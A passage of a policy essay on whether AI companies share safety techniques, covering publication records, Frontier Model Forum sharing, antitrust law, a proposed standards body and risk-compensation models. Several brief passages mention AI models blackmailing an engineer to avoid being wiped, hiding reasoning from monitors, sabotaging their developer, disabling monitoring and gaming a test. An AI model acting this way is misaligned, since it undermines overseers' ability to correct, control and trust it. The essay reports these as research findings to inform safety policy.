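Another commenter on the closed-door post argued that a business cares whether its AI supplier's model is reliable in everyday work, but has little reason to pay for a lower risk of global catastrophe. The whole world shares that risk, so a single customer bears only a tiny part of it, much as with greenhouse gases. On this view, companies will hide techniques that make a product dependable, but lose little by sharing those that prevent catastrophes. The same reasoning suggests that they will spend too little on preventing catastrophes.

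The post's author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap. A model that secretly takes over computing power for its own purposes would worry people who study catastrophic risk and also annoy the customer who pays for the computing.

A developer's decision to share also depends on the kind of safety work. A company can describe its outside audits or staff background checks without revealing how it trains its models. An incident report also reveals little about training, though it may lead to lawsuits and bad press. Alignment techniques are riskier to share because a description detailed enough to copy may contain commercially valuable information, and some techniques would help a rival build a more capable model. Cybersecurity firms, which face a similar problem, often publish general advice and share detailed instructions only with smaller groups. AI companies could do the same.

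### What companies publish now

Delaney and colleagues looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 80. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were attempts to explain what happens inside models, 10 were about how models handle unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 were about safety evaluations. Only one was about deliberately building misbehaving models to test safety methods, and none were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

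The researchers could count only papers, so these numbers don't settle whether companies hide whatever is useful. Better human feedback was the most common subject despite its obvious commercial value, which suggests that they don't. But companies may have done far more work on human feedback than they published, and little on the subjects at the bottom of the list. Some of the missing work has also been done since 2024, such as Anthropic's auditing experiment with models trained to sabotage the company.

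*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider sample, from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability, about one in eight. The companies increasingly concentrated their research on aligning and testing models before release and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. This is unfortunate for sharing because companies have by far the best records of how their models fail in ordinary use, and outsiders can't easily reproduce those records.

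Accounts of OpenAI's publication practice conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of its research on risks to humanity's survival was published. Both could be right, because French-Owen described the company as concentrating on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. That would fit the prediction that companies hide the safety work customers care about, but there are more ordinary explanations. Practical safety work often consists of engineering improvements too small to merit a paper, and publishing details of bioweapons safeguards could help people get around them.

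Other former employees had less freedom than Gao. Steven Adler said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to risks to humanity's survival. A former policy researcher said the approval process had slowed over several years, and found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution. When a developer holds back an unsolved problem, competitors with the same problem miss an early warning that would help them.

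Google DeepMind has introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and authors must persuade several colleagues before they can publish, according to an April 2025 *Financial Times* report summarised in the closed-door post. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The policy covers AI research in general, so a safety paper might escape it, but one that showed Gemini to be less safe than a competitor's model seems likely to be delayed.

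In late 2023, a senior Anthropic employee said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially. A lead researcher said something similar in 2025. Both added that Anthropic doesn't publish everything, and that teams consider whether a result is useful enough to justify the effort of writing it up. This policy is more generous than a purely selfish company would choose based on the inequality, but the evidence for it is two conversations with Anthropic employees.

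A company can also publish a result but keep the materials private. In 2026 OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its behaviour on a range of alignment tests. It did not release the training scenarios or data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own and trained gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, for only 100 steps. They reproduced the main results, and the trained model also held up better when users told it to adopt a malicious character. The effect was much weaker on two other models. The researchers suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

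OpenAI got the credit for a promising technique, and rivals learned that it was worth trying, but they still had to produce the part that seems to matter most. Samyani and Jozdien have released their code, data and trained models, so the next adopter will have a better start. But they succeeded on a model from OpenAI, which invented the technique, so their result is weak evidence that the method will work for a competitor.

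### Joint papers

Researchers at competing companies sometimes write papers together. OpenAI warned in 2025 that models could learn to hide their reasoning from people who monitor it, and a large group from several organisations soon issued a joint warning. A more recent example is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for misaligned behaviour. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Apollo, and the others come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI.

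The paper is about why some of a model's habits become more common during reinforcement learning, and it offers a way to measure the pressures responsible. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn an average score of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.4. If training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its score, flattering answers will rise from 50% to 60% of the total in one round, although nobody meant to reward flattery.

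A Cambridge team had published a similar account a few weeks earlier. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait. In its simplest form:

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and score / average score

The covariance measures how strongly the trait and the score vary together. In the flattery example, it is 0.05 and the average score is 0.5, which gives the same rise of 10 percentage points. Soubki and colleagues found that such estimates closely matched the results when they trained real language models.

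The close timing suggests that the companies would have gained little by keeping the idea secret. When an outsider is only weeks behind, the competitive advantage of secrecy and the safety benefit of sharing both last only weeks. A short lead doesn't reduce the credit for publishing first, so it favours publication. This reasoning applies best to theory, which academics can develop with modest computing power. They would find it much harder to reinvent a method discovered by running hundreds of experiments on a frontier model.

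A joint paper is also fairly easy to share, because any developer can use a formula on its own training runs without seeing anyone else's data. The Apollo paper includes a notice that its research agenda reflects the views of the Apollo authors and not necessarily those of the others or their employers. The paper shows that OpenAI and Anthropic let individual researchers work together on a basic question, which is a smaller commitment than agreeing to exchange their best techniques.

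### Techniques tested on unreleased models

Rivals may most need the techniques that companies have tested on their strongest unreleased models, since a competitor a few months behind will soon train something similar. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies doubted that their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

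Companies do publish some of this work eventually. Anthropic described its ethical-advice training in May 2026, about six months after it released Claude Opus 4.5, the first model it had trained with the new methods. Competitors therefore learned about the technique well after Anthropic had begun to rely on it, and they saw detailed results only for older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer at the frontier.

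A company has good reasons to wait until a model's release to publish its techniques for controlling it. A paper about controlling an unreleased model would reveal what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and outsiders couldn't check the results without access to the model. Releasing the model removes much of the need for secrecy, and companies usually publish a safety report at that point. If a company decides never to release a model, the lessons from controlling it could stay private for as long as the model does.

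Companies could share these lessons directly, without publishing them. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared the arrangement to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. He said that collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an exemption from antitrust law. He did not say whether the companies were exchanging alignment techniques or only warnings about threats.

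## Industry information-sharing bodies and competition law

American frontier developers already have a standing private channel for exchanging safety information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When it launched in July 2023, its mandate included building a secure way for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share such information, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and the legal protection it needed.

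### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as narrow.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, signs of a cyberattack |
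| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or hack computer systems, and a model's ability to act on its own |

Members also accept limits on how they may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's warning to improve its filters, tests or monitoring, or to generate training data that corrects a known weakness, but not to make its product more capable. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors.

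The three categories fit problems better than solutions. Suppose a member discovers that its email agent will blackmail an engineer to avoid being wiped. The member could plausibly report this as a flaw, or as a finding about the model's autonomy. The ethical-advice data that Anthropic used against this behaviour doesn't fit any category as well, because it is not a flaw, a threat or a dangerous capability. A rival that received only the warning could write its own training data, but would have to find out for itself which data worked.

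The boundary may be looser in practice. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, mentions "enhanced safety protocols" among the things members have exchanged, along with security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. A safety protocol could well be a solution, though the Forum doesn't describe any of the protocols. Members are also allowed to use the shared information for safety research. They probably do share some methods, but the agreement's main purpose is to circulate warnings.

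Warnings can still reduce the alignment tax. Finding a serious flaw may take months of testing, and a company that hears about it from a competitor can start fixing it straight away. A warning saves less than a complete technique because each member has to develop its own fix.

### What outsiders can check

Before the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler arrangement using material its members had already published. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on how attackers were using its models, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. According to the progress update, members have since exchanged information in all three categories and used it to make their models safer. The Forum has also used these exchanges to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions about subjects such as biology or hacking that a scientist or an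 attacker might ask.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because neither the update nor the May brief gives the number of warnings exchanged or the time recipients took to act on them. The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" without giving an example of a warning from one company that led to a repair at another. It has good reason not to describe an unrepaired jailbreak, but it could publish totals, such as the number of flaws reported and the share repaired within 30 days. Without such totals, outsiders can't tell whether companies are sharing many serious flaws or a few trivial ones.

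Members would not take part without some secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear that it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government that something has gone wrong. If telling competitors about a near miss created a legal duty to report it, some companies would tell nobody. This worry is reasonable, but secrecy also means that the public learns least about the exchanges that members find most useful.

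### What smaller developers miss

The Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that no start-ups or smaller companies belong to it, and that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI doesn't either. DeepSeek and Mistral, two of the companies that the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades for safety, are also not members.

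In the first worked example, a developer working alone paid $120m for a technique that others could adapt and run for $30m. If the developer shared it only within the Forum, the other five members would each pay $30m, but a start-up outside would still pay $120m. The start-up would save as much as before by skipping the safety work, and if it did the work, it would now be at a cost disadvantage to its larger competitors. Open publication would reduce the start-up's cost to $30m too, without requiring it to sign anything.

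A closed group is better for material that nobody should publish, such as working jailbreaks. Developers can often separate this material from the technique itself. For example, they can publish a filter's design and share the attacks they use to test it only within the group. Small developers outside the group would then get most of the benefit, though they would need to find their own attacks or pay someone else to test the filter.

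The Forum plans to let more companies in. In February it announced a trial of voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it said it also wanted to distribute more safety tools outside its membership. But each new participant might leak or misuse what it learns, so members may share less of their sensitive information as the group grows. The trial is therefore more likely to help a seventh or eighth large company than a start-up with twenty employees, which will mostly depend on what the members publish.

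### Exchanging a method and agreeing to delay

Competition law affects the two main kinds of safety cooperation very differently. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as per se violations, without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

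Suppose two developers exchange a training method that makes agents less likely to sabotage code. Each company can still decide whether to use the method, what to charge and when to release its next model. Customers may get two better products, and the companies avoid paying for the same research twice. Under the rule of reason, a court would have little harm to weigh against these benefits. The exchange would become legally riskier if the researchers also discussed prices or release dates, or if the companies agreed that neither would use the method before the other did.

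If the same companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would need to worry about losing them to the other in the meantime. Such an agreement resembles a limit on output, and Just Security warns that a court could treat it as a per se violation.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety motive helps less than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A company defending an exchange of safety techniques would therefore do better to stress benefits to customers and savings on research, which a court can count as benefits to competition. A lower risk of catastrophe carries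 less weight in court, though it may be worth far more to the world.

The law thus restricts cooperation least on discovery costs, which sharing can reduce anyway, and most on delay, a running cost that companies find hard to bear alone. Just Security gives the example of an executive order that asked developers to let the US government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but each would fear losing customers if the others stuck to 30. They could solve this problem by agreeing on 90 days, but antitrust lawyers worry most about that kind of agreement. Sharing techniques might shorten the testing that each company needs, but a company that waited alone would still be at a disadvantage.

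### How much the law prevents

Many exchanges that would probably be legal may never happen because nobody at the company is sure enough to approve them. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can still ask either agency for its view of a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious company lawyers would be unlikely to let ordinary employees cooperate much with their counterparts elsewhere. Lawyers have a reason to be cautious, because they may be blamed if an exchange they approve leads to a lawsuit but are unlikely to get much credit if it helps prevent a disaster.

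The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has given the most specific evidence that antitrust concerns affect members' behaviour. He testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all because of antitrust concerns. Distillation costs all of these companies money, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate against it. If antitrust concerns limited that discussion, they could easily limit one about alignment methods, where the companies have less to gain.

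Meserole's members would benefit from looser antitrust rules, as would the companies that have complained about the current ones for years. These companies can already cooperate a good deal under existing rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025, and their researchers have written papers together. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. Miller has no obvious reason to play down the risk to clients.

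Antitrust law is an even weaker excuse for not publishing. A company that puts a paper and code online has not made an agreement with a competitor, so it faces little antitrust risk. When developers keep preference data private or delay papers that might help a rival, they are mostly protecting their commercial advantage. Looser antitrust rules would mainly help with material that companies are willing to share with each other but can't safely publish, such as jailbreaks and details of unreleased models.

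### The September 2026 talks

In his September 12 essay, Dario Amodei urged developers to slow down and wanted antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. Three days later, Chris Lehane disclosed OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think this work required an antitrust waiver.

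The two positions can be reconciled. Amodei was asking for permission for companies to slow down together, which carries a high antitrust risk. Lehane was talking about safety coordination in general, much of which companies can probably do already. His statement is some evidence that OpenAI's lawyers were comfortable with the talks, though an executive who has just announced talks with competitors is unlikely to suggest that they might be illegal. It is still unclear whether the talks cover alignment methods.

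The US government reacted coolly to requests for an exemption. On the day of Lehane's announcement, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the Trump administration went further and called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors, and large AI companies could build one by agreeing on rules that small ones can't afford to follow.

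Both objections concern a coordinated slowdown, and they are much weaker against sharing techniques. A company that gives its competitors a safety method makes it cheaper for them to meet a demanding standard. The objections would apply again if the largest companies shared methods only among themselves and then lobbied for rules requiring everyone to use them.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

A narrower exemption was already before Congress. In July 2026, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. Representatives from both parties introduced it in the House. The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they warn each other about cyberattacks. Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Google and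 several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters and names the Frontier Model Forum as one of the bodies through which companies could cooperate.

Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk without telling the government first. To delay or limit a model together, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice beforehand, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The stricter requirement makes sense because a joint delay, unlike most exchanges of methods, deprives customers of something.

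The bill would cover a good deal of alignment work, although its sponsors mostly talked about Chinese distillation. Its list of risks includes theft, weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including by deceiving them. A method that stops an agent from disabling its own monitoring should therefore qualify. The bill defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and staff, so one company could give another its training data or lend it computing power to lower the recipient's running costs.

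Several conditions would limit the protection. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for a security purpose, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose. A recipient would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. These conditions would be easier to meet for a method of preventing sabotage than for a technique like RLHF, which also improves the product. If a company shared such a technique, a plaintiff would probably argue that it was really sharing product research. The protection would therefore be weakest for the techniques that rivals are most eager to adopt. It would probably not cover everyday failings such as flattery, unless they contributed to one of the listed risks.

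The bill's sharing rules also do not permit companies to exchange price or cost information. This is meant to stop them from coordinating prices, but a cautious lawyer might also object to a researcher telling a rival how much a safety method adds to the cost of running a model. A company deciding whether to adopt the method would want this information. Researchers could probably reduce the problem by reporting the extra computing as a percentage, as technical papers often do, and leaving out what the company pays for it.

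The Justice Department would have to keep notices of joint delays secret from the public, so customers might not learn that two companies had agreed to hold back a model, or why. The department could still go to court to stop an arrangement if the companies couldn't justify it, or if it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. These safeguards depend heavily on officials having the time and expertise to judge what companies tell them.

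The exemption was not law when the three companies began their talks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Claims Journal also reported that the bill included the Banks–Schiff proposal, but gave any AI proposal slim odds of passing before the end of 2026. President Trump strongly opposed new restrictions on AI, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. A company deciding in September whether to share a technique had to assume existing law would apply.

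### Guidance instead of an exemption

Most antitrust experts who answered a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, didn't want an antitrust exemption for AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer in the survey, *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), was that companies needed no exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Some respondents wanted neither. At least one was open to an exemption, and thought that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

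The Chamber selected its experts and published extracts from their answers without a count, so the survey shows the range of opinion better than the balance. The Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, not about exchanging safety techniques. Experts who reject special treatment for a joint delay would presumably see even less need for it when companies exchange a training method.

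The experts' objections to an exemption from competition law were mostly practical. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought that Congress might write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can change or withdraw guidance fairly easily. A third suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law.

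Just Security agrees that guidance would be useful but argues it would not be enough, because an agency's promise not to sue doesn't bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law. Its authors have a stake in legislation, since they developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of the Banks–Schiff bill. Still, the history of cybersecurity partly supports their argument. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the protective law about 20 months later.

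For safety techniques, agency guidance would probably achieve most of what an exemption could. The agencies could state that exchanging alignment methods, test results and descriptions of failures is normally acceptable if companies leave out prices and release plans. Company lawyers could then approve routine exchanges, and the remaining risk from private lawsuits would be small because the exchanges do so little harm to competition. Agency reassurance is much less useful for joint delays if a court might treat them as per se violations, and companies would then have a much stronger case for asking Congress for an exemption.

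### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies based the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to arrange it didn't win enough support within the Trump administration.

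According to the reports Stan summarises, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. These tasks do not include exchanging safety techniques. The companies had not publicly settled how the Authority would enforce its standards, which strongly affects whether a careless developer would heed them.

Standards could still affect how techniques spread. Forum members are free to ignore the information it shares, but a standard that required every model to pass a test for sabotage would give companies a reason to find and adapt methods that prevent it. This would work well only if the test were harder to game than Anthropic's blackmail test was, because every developer would have a strong reason to train for the score.

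Critics doubt that companies can regulate themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. In October the former FTC chair Lina Khan dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, and called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

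The three companies could also favour themselves by requiring tests that they already run. If the Authority published each required test with the software to run it and at least one method known to help a model pass, a start-up would pay only to adapt and run them.

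## Whether cheaper safety leads to more care or more speed

Sharing safety techniques could go as its supporters hope and still leave the world no safer. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool from the Centre for the Governance of AI, opens with a hopeful scenario in which researchers discover how to align many, though not all, AI systems with a fairly small loss of performance, and tell every relevant company and government. A developer could then build the same model with less risk or a more powerful model with the same risk, and it may prefer the more powerful one.

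Risk compensation, which economists also call the Peltzman effect, is the tendency to take more risks when safety improves. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no compensation, perhaps partly because drivers take years to notice that cars have become safer. The tendency surely exists to some degree, since people would drive more slowly if every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. The argument for sharing safety techniques depends on how strong the tendency is among AI developers.

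### One developer with no rivals

Risk compensation doesn't require competition. Take a single developer that chooses how capable a model to build, and call the capability k. The quality of the available safety techniques is s, and the chance of a disaster is k/s, so it rises with capability and falls with better techniques. If all goes well, the developer gains k. If there is a disaster, it loses D. Its average payoff is:

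(1 − k/s) × k − (k/s) × D = k − (k² + Dk)/s

Raising k slightly changes this payoff at a rate of 1 − (2k + D)/s. The developer does best where that rate is zero, which gives:

k = (s − D)/2, with a risk of k/s = 1/2 − D/(2s)

If s is below D, the developer builds nothing.

Suppose D is 6. When s is 10, the developer chooses a capability of 2 and runs a 20% risk. Then someone publishes techniques that raise s to 20. If the developer kept its capability at 2, the risk would fall to 10%. Instead it raises its capability to 7, which increases the risk to 35%. This is rational for the developer, because its average payoff rises from 0.4 to 2.45. But if a disaster would cause other people a loss of more than about 13.7 and they gain nothing from the model, the better techniques lower the combined payoff of the developer and everyone else.

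A limit on capability changes the result. The table compares a developer that can build anything with one that can't go above 3.

| Quality of techniques (s) | Capability, no limit | Risk, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Risk, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| 12 | 3 | 25% | 3 | 25% |
| 15 | 4.5 | 30% | 3 | 20% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% | 3 | 15% |
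| 30 | 12 | 40% | 3 | 10% |

With the limit, risk rises until s reaches 12 and then falls. A small improvement from 10 to 12 therefore increases risk, and s has to pass 15 before risk is lower than it was at 10.

The limit on AI capability might be a law, a shortage of chips, or ignorance of how to build anything stronger. Developers might also have little reason to go further, as in aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements mostly made it safer, because passengers gain very little from reckless flying.

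The result also depends on D, which measures how much worse a disaster is for the developer than building nothing. If D is zero, the developer always accepts a 50% risk, and better techniques only change how much capability it gets in return. If D is higher, the developer starts with less risk, but better techniques can raise it further. With D at 9, improving techniques from s = 10 to s = 20 raises the risk from 5% to 27.5%. In the unlimited case, better techniques lower the risk only if D is negative, which would mean the developer preferred a disaster to building nothing.

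Dividing k by s is another strong assumption. It means that doubling s lets the developer double its capability at the same risk. Some techniques may not work like that. Suppose one halves the risk of models with a capability of up to 2 but does nothing for stronger ones. Going above 2 would bring back the old risk, so the developer stays at 2 and its risk falls from 20% to 10%.

The developer in the model also knows exactly how good the techniques are. If the techniques had raised s from 10 to only 12 but the developer believed the figure was 20, it would build a system with a capability of 7 and run a 58% risk. A test that revealed the true figure would lead it to lower the capability to 3 and the risk to 25%. This is a good reason to publish evaluations of a technique's weaknesses along with the technique. Tests can also lead a developer that was too pessimistic to take more risk, but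 it would then be accepting that risk knowingly.

### Are AI companies holding back?

Risk compensation can only happen if worries about safety are holding a developer back. A company that already builds and releases the strongest model it can cannot respond to a better safety technique by moving faster, so the technique makes its model safer. This is a serious objection to applying the idea of risk compensation to AI, and it probably fit the industry fairly well a few years ago, when money, chips and ideas seemed to limit companies much more than fear of a catastrophe did.

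RLHF made models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones than they otherwise would have. This effect is separate from RLHF making the models more useful.

The objection looks weaker now. Mills reported in November 2026 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. If a company is holding back a model for this reason, a safety technique borrowed from a rival might lead it to release the model. The release could still be good if the technique worked well enough. But it may no longer be true that better techniques almost always lower risk.

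A lot of safety work also measures a risk without reducing it. If developers disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one is likely to press ahead while the others hesitate. Sharing evidence could make that developer more careful, so risk compensation is a weaker argument against sharing evaluations than against sharing training methods.

### A race between two states

Competition gives a developer another reason to take risks, because waiting may let a rival win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses this problem for two states racing to use a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. The paper is still a preliminary draft, but it contains the most detailed account of how safety research can backfire in a race.

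Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both sides can see. In every round, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can make a full deployment, using its most powerful version, or a partial one, using a weaker version that it understands better. If the round ends without a winner or a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe and always works, so both states have a reason to wait.

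These odds apply to a state at level 2 in the paper's main example, if a full deployment carries a 15% risk and the other state does nothing.

| | State wins | Disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Partial deployment | 45% | 5% | 50% |

When both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and the other goes only if nothing happens. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random.

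The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both sides get −1 if there is a disaster. The paper calls e, which is between 0 and 1, enmity. With enmity at 0.3, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. Both states would always rather lose than have a disaster, but each knows the other might cause one.

In the low-enmity example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a 25% chance of moving up after a round. Behaviour changes when the risk of a full deployment is about 17%, and again at about 20%. The last column shows the overall risks found by solving the model with the paper's settings.

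| Risk per full deployment | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy partially | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys partially and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy fully | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy fully at every stage | 17% |
| 10% | Both deploy fully at every stage | 11% |
| 6% | Both deploy fully at every stage | 6% |

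If researchers reduce the risk of a full deployment from 22% to 16% and tell both states how, every deployment becomes safer. But the overall risk rises from 4% to 17%, because the states stop waiting and use their most powerful versions immediately. One state's caution also depends on the other's. At 22%, the leader is willing to wait partly because it expects both sides to be fairly careful if the laggard catches up. At 16%, it no longer expects this, so it has much less reason to wait.

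Below 17%, the states have already given up all caution, so further improvements reduce the overall risk almost one for one. Even at 6%, though, the overall risk is higher than it was when full deployment was too dangerous to use.

When enmity is higher, safety improvements start to help at a higher level of risk. With enmity at 0.6, the states deploy fully as long as the risk of doing so is below roughly 30%, so lowering that risk from 29% to 18% cuts the overall risk from about 31% to 19%. With enmity at 0.3, the same improvement raises the overall risk from 4% to 9%. Bitter rivals face more danger, but safety research is more likely to help them because they were already being reckless.

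According to GovAI's abstract for *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if competitors aren't using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making them safer. This result survives several changes to the paper's model, including more than two racers, disasters that harm only the state responsible, and a highest knowledge level that is no longer perfectly safe. At some settings, the model has more than one stable pattern of behaviour. The paper always uses the safest one, so real rivals might do worse.

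Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can reduce the risk substantially. Alternatively, researchers could make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states use it instead of the dangerous one. The second suggestion is easier to follow, because a researcher who waits has to guess how close rivals are to changing their behaviour, and people who use the technology in the meantime go without the protection.

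Unlike the states in the model, AI companies release many products instead of competing for one decisive victory, and they can win back customers they lose. Their enmity is therefore probably fairly low. In the model, low enmity reduces the overall danger but makes a modest safety improvement more likely to backfire.

### How much of the gain developers give back

Other models of AI races suggest that developers' responses undo only part of the safety they gain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. When they race, each initially devotes 50%, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the companies respond.

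| Productivity of safety research | Computing spent on capability | Risk if companies had not sped up | Actual risk | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The companies race faster in every case but still end up safer, because they were already going fast and at 95% they have no more computing power to move into capability research.

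Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's scenario and describes the calibration as illustrative, so the fractions of the gain given back are not estimates for real companies. The model also fixes safety research at 5% of each company's computing. A real company that received better techniques from a rival might cut its own safety research, which would offset more of the gain.

The kind of safety improvement may matter as much as its size. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh describe two competing AI companies and a safety threshold that rises as alignment research advances. There is no risk of disaster while both companies' models stay within the threshold, but once the leading model exceeds it, a disaster can end both companies' profits at any time. The companies can race at full speed or advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

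If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs determine what they do:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β), upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

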